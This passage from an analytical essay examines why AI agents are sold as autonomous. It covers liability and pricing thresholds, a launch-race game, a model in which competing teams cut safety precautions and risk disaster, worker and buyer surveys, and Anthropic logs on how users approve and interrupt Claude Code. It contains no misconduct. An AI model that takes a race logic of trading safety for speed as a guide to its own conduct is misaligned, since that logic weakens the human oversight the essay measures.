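If a wrong closure costs the seller $0.50, the agent should close any case in which its confidence exceeds one third, including many that it is more likely to get wrong than right. If a wrong closure costs the seller $9, the agent should close a case only when its confidence exceeds 90 percent.

The gap between these thresholds matters most when an error does $9 of damage but the seller pays only $0.50 of it under the contract. At 60 percent confidence, the seller earns $60 in fees from 100 closures and pays $20 for the 40 errors. The shop and its customers lose another $340. The buyer has some reason to tolerate errors, because every handoff takes a worker's time, but it has no reason to prefer a threshold of one third.

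Contracts can change the threshold without changing the model. If the seller earned $0.40 for each handoff, the agent that faces a $0.50 penalty would close only above 60 percent confidence. Heavy liability works only if someone finds the errors. Suppose the shop discovers one wrong closure in ten and pays the usual fee for the other nine. The nine undiscovered errors earn the seller $9, and the discovered one costs $9. The seller breaks even on its mistakes and gains from every correct closure, so it does best by closing everything.

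A company without venture funding would respond to the same contract in the same way. Investors matter here only if they influence whether the seller chooses outcome pricing or how it divides the risk with its customers.

A seller that takes responsibility for the result may also employ people to check the agent's work. Suppose the seller earns $1 for a correct closure and loses $9 for a wrong one, and the agent is 80 percent confident. Closing the case without a check loses $1 on average. If the seller pays a reviewer $0.30 to correct any mistake first, and the reviewer never misses one, it makes $0.70. The agent working alone is more profitable only above 97 percent confidence. Below that, the shop still receives a finished refund, but one of the seller's employees has checked it. The product is then marketed as more autonomous, though the agent may act alone hardly more often than before.

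Investors have a reason to dislike this arrangement even when it is profitable. The economist Brynjolfsson (2022) writes in *The Turing Trap* that many investors prefer "scalable" business models, which often means businesses that can grow without hiring. A seller with reviewers has to hire more of them as it wins customers, so its investors might press it to automate the checks or to describe them as temporary.

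### Racing to launch

Sellers may also launch agents early because their rivals might. Suppose two companies can each sell an agent now or wait until they have finished testing it. The table gives illustrative payoffs, with the first company's payoff before the second's:

| | Second company waits | Second company launches |
|---|---|---|
| First company waits | 5, 5 | 1, 7 |
| First company launches | 7, 1 | 3, 3 |

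If the second company waits, the first gets 7 by launching and 5 by waiting. If the second launches, the first gets 3 by launching and 1 by waiting. Launching is better by 2 in either case, and the same is true for the second company. So both launch and get 3, although each would have got 5 if both had waited.

If each company that launches must pay 3 for the failures of its untested agent, both companies wait. A company that launches alone then earns 4, less than the 5 it would earn by waiting. If its rival launches, it earns 0 by launching too and 1 by waiting. Any charge above 2 has this effect, provided the launching company pays it. If customers bear the cost of the failures instead, both companies still launch.

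The game has no investor in it, and two founders spending their own savings would face the same temptation. Investors change the outcome if they reward a launch with a higher valuation. If that reward is worth 2 to each company, launching is again the better choice, by 1, whatever the rival does, even after the charge of 3. Investor pressure could therefore cancel the restraint that liability created. A fund that owned equal shares of both companies would instead want both to wait, since together they earn 10 by waiting and 6 by launching.

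*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem in more detail for teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A parameter e, for enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

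When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a small cut in safety of size ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so the cut gains it ε × s × e/µ. The cost is a greater risk of disaster if it wins, which would have happened with probability 1/n anyway, so the cost is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the two are equal, which gives:

s = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

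With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If enmity (e) falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions and the risk disappears. In this model, teams that know each other's capabilities face a higher risk. For two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to about 67 percent, because the leader takes more risks when the other team is close behind.

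A market for refund agents differs from this race, which has a single winner, because several companies can sell agents and a shop can switch between them. A disaster in the model ruins every team, whereas an agent that pays the wrong customers mainly harms its own buyers and may send them to a more careful rival. Armstrong and colleagues also have each team choose its safety level once, but a software company can launch to a few customers, watch for errors and add approvals later. The model fits best where the first seller to sign a customer keeps it for years, since a slower seller then misses years of revenue and waiting for better tests may mean losing the market.

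### Replacement without venture funds

Brynjolfsson published his essay in 2022, before the boom in AI agents. He distinguishes automation, in which machines replicate what people already do, from augmentation, in which machines enable people to do new things. He argues that markets can produce too much automation, and that researchers, managers and policymakers all contribute to the excess.

For researchers, an existing human skill is a convenient target. It shows that the task is possible and useful, and professors can assign it to graduate students. Managers see labor as the largest item in almost every company's budget. They can swap a machine into a single task without redesigning the business, and they can easily measure the improvement. Cutting costs is also often easier than finding new customers.

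Tax policy also encourages replacement. Brynjolfsson, citing Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, says the United States taxes labor much more heavily than plant and equipment. He imagines two companies that each use AI to make $1 billion in profit, one with a thousand employees and one with none. Both owe corporate tax, but the first also generates payroll tax and income tax on its workers' wages. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37 percent on wages and 20 percent on long-term capital gains. Companies also have too little reason to pay for the skills that augmentation requires, because workers they train may leave for a competitor.

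Brynjolfsson argues that companies don't bear all the consequences of their choices, because the loss of a job also hurts the worker's community, and an employer has no reason to consider that harm. These incentives can therefore make it profitable for companies to automate more than would be best for society.

These incentives can exist without a venture fund. They are much older than AI agents, as are the skewed returns of venture capital, so without the improvement in models, neither can explain why so many products changed between 2022 and 2026.

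Brynjolfsson also thinks augmentation creates far more value than automation. His example is Amazon, which reinvented the bookstore and became enormous, whereas replacing bookstore cashiers with robots would have saved only a little money. This poses a problem for the investor explanation, because a fund looking for extreme winners should want companies like Amazon.

A fund may prefer replacement because it cares about how much value its company can keep. Brynjolfsson says that workers receive more of the gains from augmentation, while owners and entrepreneurs receive more of the gains from automation. Suppose an assistant creates $10 billion of value and its seller keeps 10 percent, while an agent creates $6 billion and its seller keeps 30 percent. The assistant is better for the economy, but the agent's seller makes $1.8 billion instead of $1 billion. A wage budget is also easier to put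 in a pitch than a market for work that nobody does yet. Amazon is a strong counterexample, since its owners kept much of the value it created.

*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) criticizes *The Turing Trap*, arguing that the distinction between automation and augmentation is vague, too little tested and weakly supported by economic history. It blames much older political and economic incentives, and asks why people contest the automation of office work after accepting the automation of manual work. Brynjolfsson concedes in a note that the line between replacing and assisting workers can be hard to draw in practice. With the same agent settling the dull refund cases, the shop could lay off half its support staff or have them call customers whose orders arrived damaged.

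The historical record doesn't clearly support Brynjolfsson's theory either. By his own account, augmentation has mattered more than automation for most of the past two centuries, and median wages have grown more than tenfold since 1820. If markets have always favored automation, that bias was too weak to prevent this. He argues that newer technologies are different. He also reports that in a 2018 study of 950 occupations, he and his colleagues found none in which machine learning could do every task. That study predates language-model agents, so it is poor evidence of what they can do now, but it is a reason to be careful with claims that a product does a whole job.

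### How strong is the motive?

In theory, a venture fund has a motive to prefer replacement if the possible return is large enough to make up for the lower chance of success. This motive affects the product if the founder would otherwise have chosen something safer, and it is most dangerous to customers when they bear the losses from the agent's mistakes. To measure how strong the motive is, a researcher would need the odds that investors had in mind, the terms of sellers' contracts and some record of what founders would have built with funding from other sources.

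Investors may not know the odds. If each of 30 startups in a fund has a 3 percent chance of a huge success, the fund still has a 40 percent chance of having none. If the true chance is 1 percent, too low to justify the agent in the earlier example, the fund has a 74 percent chance of having none. Partners can't reliably tell these cases apart from one fund's results, and they will have moved on to the next fund before most of those results are in. Investors may also not be calculating the odds at all. Stanford thinks that AI is probably in a bubble and that envy and fear of missing out are behind much of the investment.

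## What workers and buyers say they want

Investor pressure explains less about autonomous agents if workers and employers were already asking for them. For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, a much-quoted Stanford University study, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks from their own jobs. They also asked 52 AI experts how much of the same work AI could do. They collected the answers between January and May 2025 and called the database WORKBank. Brynjolfsson, a co-author, had argued in *The Turing Trap* that markets can produce too much automation. The Office of Naval Research, the National Science Foundation and Stanford's Digital Economy Lab supported the study, and its acknowledgements name no AI company as a funder.

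### Two questions about each task

The tasks come from O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of what each occupation involves. Shao and colleagues kept tasks that people can do on a computer and usually do at least once a month, such as analyzing a borrower's financial statements to judge a loan's risk. Workers rated only tasks they had done themselves. Before the first rating, they considered how much they enjoyed the task and how worried they would be about their job if an AI could do it.

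They then rated, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"), how much they would want an AI to do the task if it could do it completely. In principle, this condition sets aside doubts about reliability, so a support worker who would reject today's refund agent because it pays the wrong customers could still answer 5.

The second question was how much collaboration between the worker and the AI "would be needed to complete this task effectively". The five possible answers make up the Human Agency Scale. The refund examples in the table are illustrative:

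| Level | Human involvement | With a refund request |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | None | The agent pays the refund and replies to the customer |
| H2 | A little input gives the best result | The worker answers an occasional question about store policy |
| H3 | An equal partnership does better than either side alone | The worker judges the photograph of the shoes, and the agent checks the order and drafts the reply |
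| H4 | The agent needs a person's input to succeed | The agent prepares the case, and the worker decides it |
| H5 | The agent can't function without continuous involvement | The worker directs every step |

The scale runs in the opposite direction from Feng and colleagues' five levels, and it describes what a task requires rather than how a developer designed a product.

Shao and colleagues treat answers to the second question as the level of involvement workers want, but those answers partly reflect what workers think AI can do. A worker who thinks AI makes too many mistakes would answer H4 even if she would love to be rid of refunds. The first question is therefore the better measure of what workers want.

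### Which tasks workers would hand over

Workers gave an average score above 3 to 46.1 percent of the tasks. Strong feelings were rare, with only about 7 percent of tasks averaging 4 or more and about 6 percent averaging 2 or less. Workers who answered 3 or higher could choose reasons from a list, and in 69 percent of these responses they chose freeing their time for more valuable work.

Tax preparers gave scheduling appointments with clients a 5.0, the highest score of any task. Computer support specialists gave 4.5 to recording problems and their fixes. At the low end, ticket agents gave 1.5 to tracing lost baggage and 1.67 to contacting customers about changed travel plans. Accountants gave 1.75 to preparing and examining financial records, which is close to the work that Bek's Sequoia essay proposes taking over from them. In arts, design and media, only 17.1 percent of tasks scored above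 3, according to the project website, Stanford SALT Lab's *Future of Work with AI Agents*. One art director would let AI summarize her to-do list but never use it to replace artists.

Workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed (a correlation of −0.28, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship) and tasks where they feared for their jobs (−0.22). Both correlations are weak. The scores of individual tasks are also unreliable, because the researchers collected 7,016 ratings for 844 tasks, or at most about eight per task on average. In their statistical model, the leftover variance between individual ratings is 1.254, so an average of eight ratings has a standard error of about 0.40 points (√(1.254 / 8)). The variance between tasks is 0.066, so the real differences between tasks have a standard deviation of only about 0.26 points (√0.066). With eight ratings, a task whose true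 average is 3.2 would score below 3 about three times in ten.

So the survey is better evidence about workers in general than about any one task. But most respondents came through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and they may be more comfortable with software than their colleagues.

The results support the idea that users have their own reasons for wanting agents to have some autonomy. But they don't show that workers want to be replaced, because the questions were about tasks rather than whole jobs. A support worker can want an agent to keep her records, or even settle the dull refunds, without wanting to lose her job.

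### Partnership, or doubts about AI?

In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers chose H3, the equal partnership, for more tasks than any other level. Editors were the only group that mostly chose H5. Workers chose a higher level of human involvement than the experts did for 47.5 percent of tasks, and chose two levels higher for 16.4 percent. The two groups agreed on 26.9 percent, and the experts chose a higher level for the rest, about a quarter of the tasks. Financial examiners mostly chose H4 for their work, while the experts mostly chose H1. Aerospace engineers mostly chose H3, while the experts chose H5.

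Shao and colleagues expect friction as AI improves, because workers prefer more involvement than the technology requires. Some of the disagreement between workers and experts may be about facts rather than preferences, since the experts know more about AI and the workers know more about the tasks. If workers are underestimating AI, many may accept more autonomous products after trying them. If the experts are overlooking exceptions that only someone in the job would know about, an agent at H1 would fail in ways its developers don't expect. The experts agreed only moderately with each other about the level each task needed, scoring 0.51 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

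Press coverage has made workers sound more united than they were. Stanford HAI's *What Workers Really Want from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a news article from the university's AI institute, reports that 45.2 percent of respondents wanted an equal partnership. That figure is actually the share of occupations (47 of 104), and an occupation can be in this group even if many of its members chose something else. The article also reports that 45 percent doubted AI's accuracy and reliability, but this is 45 percent of the 28 percent who voiced any fear or concern when they described how they might use AI, or about 13 percent of all participants.

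### The 41 percent figure

Shao and colleagues also tried to find out whether startups are automating the tasks that workers want automated. They divided the tasks into four zones according to the workers' desire for automation and the experts' view of what AI could do. These are the shares of all tasks in each zone:

| | AI is capable | AI is not yet capable |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' desire is high | "Green light", 43.1% | "R&D opportunity", 12.7% |
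| Workers' desire is low | "Red light", 31.6% | "Low priority", 12.6% |

They then used an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, to pick out the 1,723 AI-related companies among the 5,156 that Y Combinator listed on its website in April 2025. The same model matched these companies to tasks in WORKBank, and 41.0 percent of the matches were in the two zones where workers' desire is low.

The 41 percent figure from Shao and colleagues is the share of matches between AI startups and tasks that fall in the low-desire zones, where people don't want the work automated. Shao and colleagues describe it correctly elsewhere but once call it a share of companies. Stanford HAI comes close to the same mistake when it reports that much AI implementation is "either unwanted or technically not possible". The two shares can be very different. If one company matches ten low-desire tasks and nine other companies each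 match one high-desire task, 10 of the 19 matches, or 53 percent, are in the low-desire zones, but only one of the ten companies matches any low-desire task.

The low-desire zones contain 44.2 percent of all tasks, so startups that picked tasks at random would have about 44 percent of their matches there. The actual share is slightly lower. If anything, Y Combinator's companies leaned towards the tasks that workers wanted automated, though Shao and colleagues found no significant difference between zones in the number of companies per task. Their criticism is that startups don't favor the tasks workers most want to hand over, which is much milder than the press coverage suggested.

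"Low desire" doesn't mean that workers objected, either. The study doesn't give its cutoff between high and low desire. It can't have counted only tasks that scored above 3 as high, because just 46.1 percent of tasks did, while 55.8 percent are in the high-desire zones. The researchers may have included tasks that averaged exactly 3. Either way, workers want a task just below the cutoff automated almost "moderately", and with so few ratings per task, many tasks near the cutoff could be misclassified. Such errors would also hide a real tendency of startups to seek out or avoid unpopular automation.

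The most serious problem for the replacement thesis is how the model matched companies to tasks. Its instructions were to decide whether the workers who do a task were "a primary or explicitly intended user group" of the company's product, and to answer no when in doubt. They didn't cover whether the product replaced those workers or helped them. A drawing assistant for graphic designers would match the designers' tasks, most of which are unpopular candidates for automation, even if designers loved it. WithCoverage, which sells to chief financial officers, should not match insurance brokers' tasks, because brokers don't use it. A law firm staffed by agents, which Y Combinator asked founders to start in 2025, would have no outside lawyers as users. The method therefore probably misses many companies that set out to replace people, and the 41 percent figure can't measure how common they are.

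In the study, the number of newly funded companies matched to each zone followed roughly parallel trends from 2006 to April 2025. If the replacement thesis had pushed founders into work that people wanted to keep, the low-desire zones should have grown faster once investors began promoting the thesis in 2024. They didn't, but the data cover only about a year after Foundation Capital's first essay, and the matching method would have missed the companies that mattered most. A better test would separate companies that sell to workers from companies that sell to those workers' employers, then compare how much the workers wanted each group's tasks automated.

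### What software buyers told Gartner

Employers have more influence over what startups can sell. In May and June 2025, Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 managers responsible for business software at organizations with at least 250 employees. While 75 percent were piloting or deploying agents of some kind, or had already done so, only 15 percent were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents, which Gartner defined as tools that pursue a goal without needing human oversight. The difference in actual use is larger than these figures suggest, because the 15 percent includes managers who were only considering fully autonomous agents.

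Their reasons had more to do with the available products than with autonomy. Only 19 percent had high or complete trust in their vendor's ability to protect them from hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes produce. Three quarters believed that agents gave attackers a new way into their organization, and only 13 percent strongly agreed that they had the right rules and controls for managing agents. A manager with these worries might buy an autonomous agent later, if it became more reliable. The answers are consistent with a buyer who wants cheaper work but doesn't yet trust the seller, and are harder to reconcile with the idea that startups were claiming full autonomy in 2025 because most large customers had asked for it.

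Gartner concluded that agents were unlikely to replace workers soon, since only 7 percent of the managers strongly agreed that they would do so within two to four years. But another 29 percent somewhat agreed, so more than a third agreed at least somewhat. That period is much shorter than the life of a venture fund. The managers' job is to buy software, and the head of a support department, who controls the wage budget that a refund agent might reduce, could have answered differently.

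Customers who bought agents were often disappointed. In an October 2025 survey of marketing-technology leaders by Gartner (2025), 81 percent were piloting or using agents, and 45 percent said vendors' agents didn't deliver the promised business performance. Gartner attributed this partly to customers' lack of skills and infrastructure.

In June 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that organizations would cancel more than 40 percent of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or poor risk controls. It also published a poll of 3,412 attendees of one of its webinars, in which 19 percent said their organization had invested significantly in agents and 42 percent said it had invested conservatively. The poll didn't cover cancellations, so it isn't evidence for the 40 percent figure. In the same announcement, Gartner predicted that agents would make at least 15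 percent of everyday work decisions on their own by 2028, up from none in 2024.

The announcement also describes "agent washing", in which vendors rename chatbots, assistants and older automation software as agents. Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents actually did, though it didn't explain how it counted them. If this is roughly right, many vendors saw a benefit in claiming more autonomy than their products had. Investors rewarded the label, and buyers with budgets for agents could have done so just as easily.

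Gartner sells research and advice to both buyers and vendors of technology. It can profit from both hype and warnings about agents, so its commercial interest doesn't clearly bias these results in one direction.

### Buying results, or paying for usage?

*How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz of 100 chief information officers (CIOs) in 15 industries, along with interviews with more than two dozen corporate buyers. The firm published the report to help founders understand their customers. The report mentions no question about how much autonomy buyers wanted, which is surprising given how much the firm's partners had written about software becoming labor.

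The investment firm reports that CIOs were uncomfortable with outcome pricing. They worried that the results wouldn't match their business goals, that costs would be unpredictable, and that nobody could tell how much of a result was due to the AI. Most preferred to pay for usage. A seller can run an autonomous agent under either arrangement, but the replacement thesis depends on selling finished work at a price that customers compare with a salary. These buyers wanted to pay for AI more like a cloud computing service. This finding is more credible than most of what investors have published about demand because the firm had an interest in reporting the opposite.

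The survey also found that innovation budgets' share of companies' spending on language models had fallen from a quarter to 7 percent in a year, as IT departments and business units took over the bills. Buyers expected their language model budgets to grow by about 75 percent over the next year. Wang and colleagues don't report whether any of this spending replaced wages or payments to outside firms, so it could have been growing without any reduction in payroll.

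### Large companies in 2026

More recent figures come from McKinsey, a consulting firm that sells advice on adopting AI. For *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. The respondents came from 97 countries, and McKinsey weighted their answers by each country's share of world output, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Among respondents at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40 percent said their company was scaling up its use of agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller companies, the share stayed at 22 percent.

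Demand for agents is growing among large companies, but McKinsey's survey doesn't show how autonomous those agents are. Its definition covers AI systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. That would include both an agent that prepares a refund for a worker to approve and one that pays the refund unsupervised. Use within any single business function is still limited. Across companies of all sizes, 12 percent of respondents reported scaling agents in IT, the highest share for any function, and 3 percent in manufacturing.

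Only 37 percent of respondents said that AI of any kind had improved their company's earnings before interest and tax, about the same as the year before. Large companies expanded their use of agents without a matching increase in reported profits. These buyers may be right that the profits will come later, but they, like investors, are spending based on expectations.

In 2026, 39 percent of respondents expected AI to reduce their company's total employment over the coming year, up from 32 percent in the 2025 survey. This suggests that a startup promising to lower payroll costs would attract interest even without encouragement from venture funds, although respondents who expect cuts don't necessarily want them. The share who reported a decline in employment over the past year was about half the share who had predicted one.

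### Do executives trust agents to work alone?

The share of executives who trust agents ranges from 6 percent to 66 percent across surveys. The low figure is from a Harvard Business Review survey that Fortune (2025) covered in December 2025. Workato and Amazon Web Services, which both sell tools for building agents, sponsored the survey. Allwork.Space's *Do Businesses Really Trust AI* (2025) includes more of the survey's results: 43 percent trusted agents with only limited or routine tasks, and 39 percent restricted them to supervised uses or less important processes. If each respondent chose one answer, 82 percent trusted agents with some work, and the 6 percent figure alone makes respondents sound much more hostile to agents than they were.

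The high figure is from a 2026 survey of 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries, which the software company SAS commissioned. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) reports that 66 percent trusted agentic AI, compared with about three quarters who trusted generative AI in general. Nearly 90 percent said agents played some part in their organization's decisions. The question was about agents in general, so a manager who trusted an agent only because a person approved its work could have answered yes. The two surveys can't show that trust rose between 2025 and 2026.

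FutureCIO's *Trust and human oversight to define the next era of agentic AI* (2025) reports research by the consulting company Capgemini in which trust in fully autonomous agents fell from 43 percent to 27 percent in the year to July 2025. Startups were already selling "digital workers" in 2024, and buyers may have been more enthusiastic when those startups chose their products than after trying them. If so, a 2025 survey could understate the demand that founders saw a year earlier.

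Executives who don't trust agents may still let them act. A Harris Poll of 800 senior executives for Dataiku, another seller of AI software, found that 72 percent would approve agents' critical decisions even without being able to review the reasoning (Gulf News, *AI agents run companies, but do data chiefs actually trust them*). A seller could reasonably conclude that these customers' stated wish for supervision won't stop them from buying an agent that works alone.

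Most of these sponsors sell software or services for building and managing agents. They can use a finding that companies are using agents without trusting them, because they can offer to solve the problem.

In a survey by the accounting and consulting firm EY (2026), 16 percent of respondents worldwide said they had used AI that acted for them without human intervention in the past six months. Thirty-four percent said they would prefer an AI assistant to contact customer service and fix a problem without their involvement. People who would let their own agent complain about damaged shoes may still not want the shop's agent to decide the complaint.

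### Old answers and absent buyers

Survey answers about AI go out of date quickly. In the spring of 2025, the CIOs in the Andreessen Horowitz survey were moving from building their own AI applications to buying them. A year later, 32 percent of McKinsey's respondents said their organizations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with coding agents. The surveys covered different people, so they don't show a strict reversal, but better coding agents had given buyers a choice that few had before. WORKBank's answers are from early 2025, when one mathematician told the researchers that AI was "useless at this moment". Survey answers can also differ from what people allow agents to do, which usage logs record.

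Shao and colleagues acknowledge that fear of surveillance or of losing their jobs may have kept some of the workers in WORKBank from answering honestly. Most of the workers surveyed also don't decide what their employers buy.

Workers can still influence a purchase when they will use the product themselves. Many of the CIOs that Wang and colleagues surveyed had bought the business version of ChatGPT because their employees already loved it. An assistant can spread through a company this way, but employees have no such reason to recommend an agent that would replace them, so the startup selling it has to persuade their employer without their help.

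## How much autonomy people grant in use

Most public logs of how people use agents come from the companies that sell the agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sets of logs from late 2025 and early 2026. One covers Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which reads files, edits code and runs commands. The other is a sample of 998,481 individual actions by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models. Anthropic charges those customers by the amount of text its models process, so it benefits when agents run longer.

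### How long the agent runs

In Claude Code, a turn starts when the user gives an instruction and ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suggests that the longest turns got shorter because of these new users and because people went back from holiday hobby projects to narrower work tasks.

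The figure rose smoothly, without the jump at each Anthropic model release that would be expected if better models alone had lengthened these runs. Anthropic infers that experienced users were coming to trust the agent or giving it more ambitious jobs, which would support the idea that users themselves wanted more autonomy. But a smooth rise doesn't rule out better models as the main cause, because Anthropic was also improving the product every day, and a developer may need weeks with a new model before trying it on a large job.

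Anthropic also argues that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites an estimate by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the software tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic concedes that this isn't directly comparable with a 45-minute run, because METR measures how long the task would take a person, not how long the model works. An agent with that record would fail the other half of those tasks, so a developer who watches it closely isn't necessarily giving it too little autonomy.

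Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. In a separate study of its engineers, Anthropic found that the agent completed about 20 actions before needing human input, up from about 10 six months earlier. Trust and capability rose together, so these figures don't show which came first.

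### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Claude Code asks permission for each action unless the user turns on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions, people used it in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions.

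Experienced users can rely more on automatic approval and still interrupt more often, because someone who approves each step has little need to interrupt. Suppose every turn contains ten actions. Over 100 turns, a new user who approves each action by hand makes 1,000 decisions and interrupts only five times, since she can reject a bad command before it runs. An experienced user with automatic approval makes none of those decisions but interrupts nine times, perhaps because the agent has misunderstood the code or is taking too long.

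Anthropic interprets the extra interruptions as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring the agent. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because a longer turn gives users more chances to interrupt. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that an instruction typically led to about five actions when it came from a novice at the task and about 12 when it came from an expert. If new and experienced users differed by the same amount, new users would interrupt 1.0 times per 100 actions and experienced users 0.75 times. This is only a rough check, because expertise at a task isn't the same as long use of the product, but it shows that closer monitoring isn't the only possible explanation.

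The rise in automatic approval may also reflect which users stayed. People who disliked the agent probably quit long before their 750th session, and those who remained may have been more trusting from the start. Some of the change must also come from users discovering a setting that Anthropic leaves off by default. Even the most experienced users kept some manual approval in more than half of their sessions.

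### What to do and how to do it

The study of expertise covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic had a language model list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the user or the agent. Planning decisions included what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished. Execution decisions included which files to change and which commands to run. On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions.

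In a typical session, the developer handed over most of the coding but still directed the work, so one of the best-known agents of 2026 was partly an assistant. Some users delegated much more. When Claude made over 80 percent of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per instruction, twice as many as when the user made over 80 percent of the execution decisions.

People who knew the subject got more from delegating. By Anthropic's strictest measure, which requires evidence such as passing tests, novices' sessions succeeded 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users of intermediate skill or better. Knowing the problem mattered more than having a programming job. An accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert at that task. This complicates the replacement thesis, because if support work resembles coding in this respect,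 a company that dismissed its experienced support workers would lose the people best able to instruct the agent.

These figures leave out sessions that run without a person giving instructions along the way, so they understate the agent's overall autonomy. Anthropic says such sessions are a substantial share of activity.

### Chat and programmatic use

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, covers a wider range of work. It counts a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task with little or no input, either giving a single order ("translate this document") or returning only to ask for corrections. It counts a conversation as augmentation if the user develops the work with Claude, learns from it or asks it to check something. In the first edition, from early 2025, 57 percent of conversations were augmentation and 43 percent were automation.

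Later editions separate chat from the API, the interface companies use to build Claude into their own software. Anthropic published the first API figure in September 2025. The chat figures for November 2025 and February 2026 come from PPC Land, a marketing trade publication.

| | Chat | API |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 edition | 57% augmentation | not covered |
| September 2025 edition | about 50% automation | 77% automation |
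| November 2025 data | 52% augmentation | mostly automation |
| February 2026 data | 53% augmentation | automation down sharply |

In chat, automation stayed at about half of use even as startups moved from copilots to autopilots. It was much more common in the API, but an API customer is usually a company writing software, and its developers decide whether a person takes part. The high API figure is therefore evidence of what builders and buyers wanted, but only weak evidence of what the workers who deal with the results wanted.

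PPC Land attributes the later fall in API automation to a change in how tasks were classified. Anthropic (2026) explains that coding was moving from chat to the API, where Claude Code breaks a job into many small calls that the Index labels as separate tasks. The fall therefore doesn't show that companies restored human control.

The Index's automation rate also relies on a loose definition of "automation". If a support worker asks Claude to translate an apology, reads the translation and sends it herself, the Index counts the conversation as automated, even though she checked the message and took responsibility for it.

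Chat users who had signed up at least six months earlier delegated less than newer users. They were more likely to work through a task with Claude and less likely to give it a single instruction. Anthropic had guessed the opposite a year before. This finding and the Claude Code logs can both be true despite their apparent conflict, because a developer who automatically approves single steps can still go back and forth with the agent about what to build. The early chat users may also have differed from later ones and had harder work to do.

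In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) rated how much each conversation left to Claude's judgment, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more within the same kinds of task. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post contained one instruction from a person.

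Model quality explains only part of this. Among conversations that all used Sonnet models, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. This supports Feng and colleagues' argument that autonomy is a design decision. But people who already intend to delegate may be more likely to choose Claude Code, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the product.

### Agents inside other companies' products

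In the sample of API actions, 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person was involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67 percent on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds because its classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

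The logs can also miss human reviewers, such as a seller's contractors who check refunds in a separate system. The logs cover few refunds. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions, and customer service for no more than a few percent. Among the customer service actions, Anthropic found agents sorting customer requests with a high degree of autonomy.

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan and colleagues held 30- to 90-minute interviews with people who build agents, covering design, testing and operating limits. According to Anthropic's summary, they found that agents in production tend to be simple and supervised by people. Startups had been selling "digital workers" for more than a year by then, so the finding is some evidence that agents were marketed as more autonomous than they were in use. Because Pan and colleagues promised confidentiality and reported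 only combined results, readers can't compare a particular agent's actual limits with the claims on its maker's website.

### OpenClaw, a free agent

Claude Code comes from a company with a great deal of investors' money. Demand for an agent that nobody was selling would be better evidence that people wanted autonomy without a company encouraging them. OpenClaw is fairly close to such an agent. The developer Peter Steinberger released it as free, open-source software in November 2025, under an earlier name. It uses language models to carry out instructions that people send through messaging apps.

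FAUN.dev reported that by mid-February 2026 the project had over 145,000 stars on GitHub and 20,000 copies made by other developers to modify or build on. A startup's sales pitch about wage budgets can't easily explain that much interest in a free agent. Some people plainly wanted software that would act for them, and companies in Silicon Valley and China adopted the agent too.

A GitHub star takes one click and doesn't show that someone installed the agent, kept using it or let it send a message without asking first. OpenClaw took off in January 2026 after Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, went viral, so many of the stars probably came from curiosity.

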